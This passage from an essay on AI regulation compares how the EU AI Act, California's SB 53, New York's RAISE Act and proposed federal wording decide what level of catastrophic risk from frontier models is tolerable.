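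The episode is strong evidence against letting officials block AI systems without a published standard. It is weaker evidence against public authority in general, because no legislature had debated the limit or written it into law. Khlaaf and Myers West could hardly count the episode as democratic deliberation. They worry mainly about military uses of AI, where the government is a customer with its own reasons to accept a risky system. Public control over the limit therefore requires more than moving the decision from a company to the executive branch.

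The case for legislation also depends on legislators acting. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that federal AI legislation had largely stalled under a president who dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, though the White House could resist it. An election can therefore change the risk a government tolerates even if the evidence about the models stays the same. This is how the system should work if the acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, though it is a defect if that level is a technical finding.

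### What the law decides now

The European Union has the broadest statutory powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, have the developer withdraw it, or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

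Neither phrase gives a tolerable probability of harm. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, developers make the first value judgement by writing their own criteria for accepting risk, and the Commission can make a second by challenging the result if it is concerned enough.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is more specific about the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But it lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, which they must publish in a framework and follow. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for this law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that a company can give the state one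 document and follow another.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The word "unreasonable" would have allowed a court to weigh the danger against the benefits and the cost of further precautions, though probably only after a dispute had arisen. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. The agreed law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, overseen by a new state office.

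The wording of any federal power to block models would matter just as much. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block or deter models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The October draft that Bullock criticised would have required the harm to be imminent. If officials thought a model had a 5% chance of helping someone cause an epidemic within three years, they could plausibly block it under the first wording but not the second. Amodei wants any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum, so that states could set stricter tests. The October draft would have removed some of that freedom.
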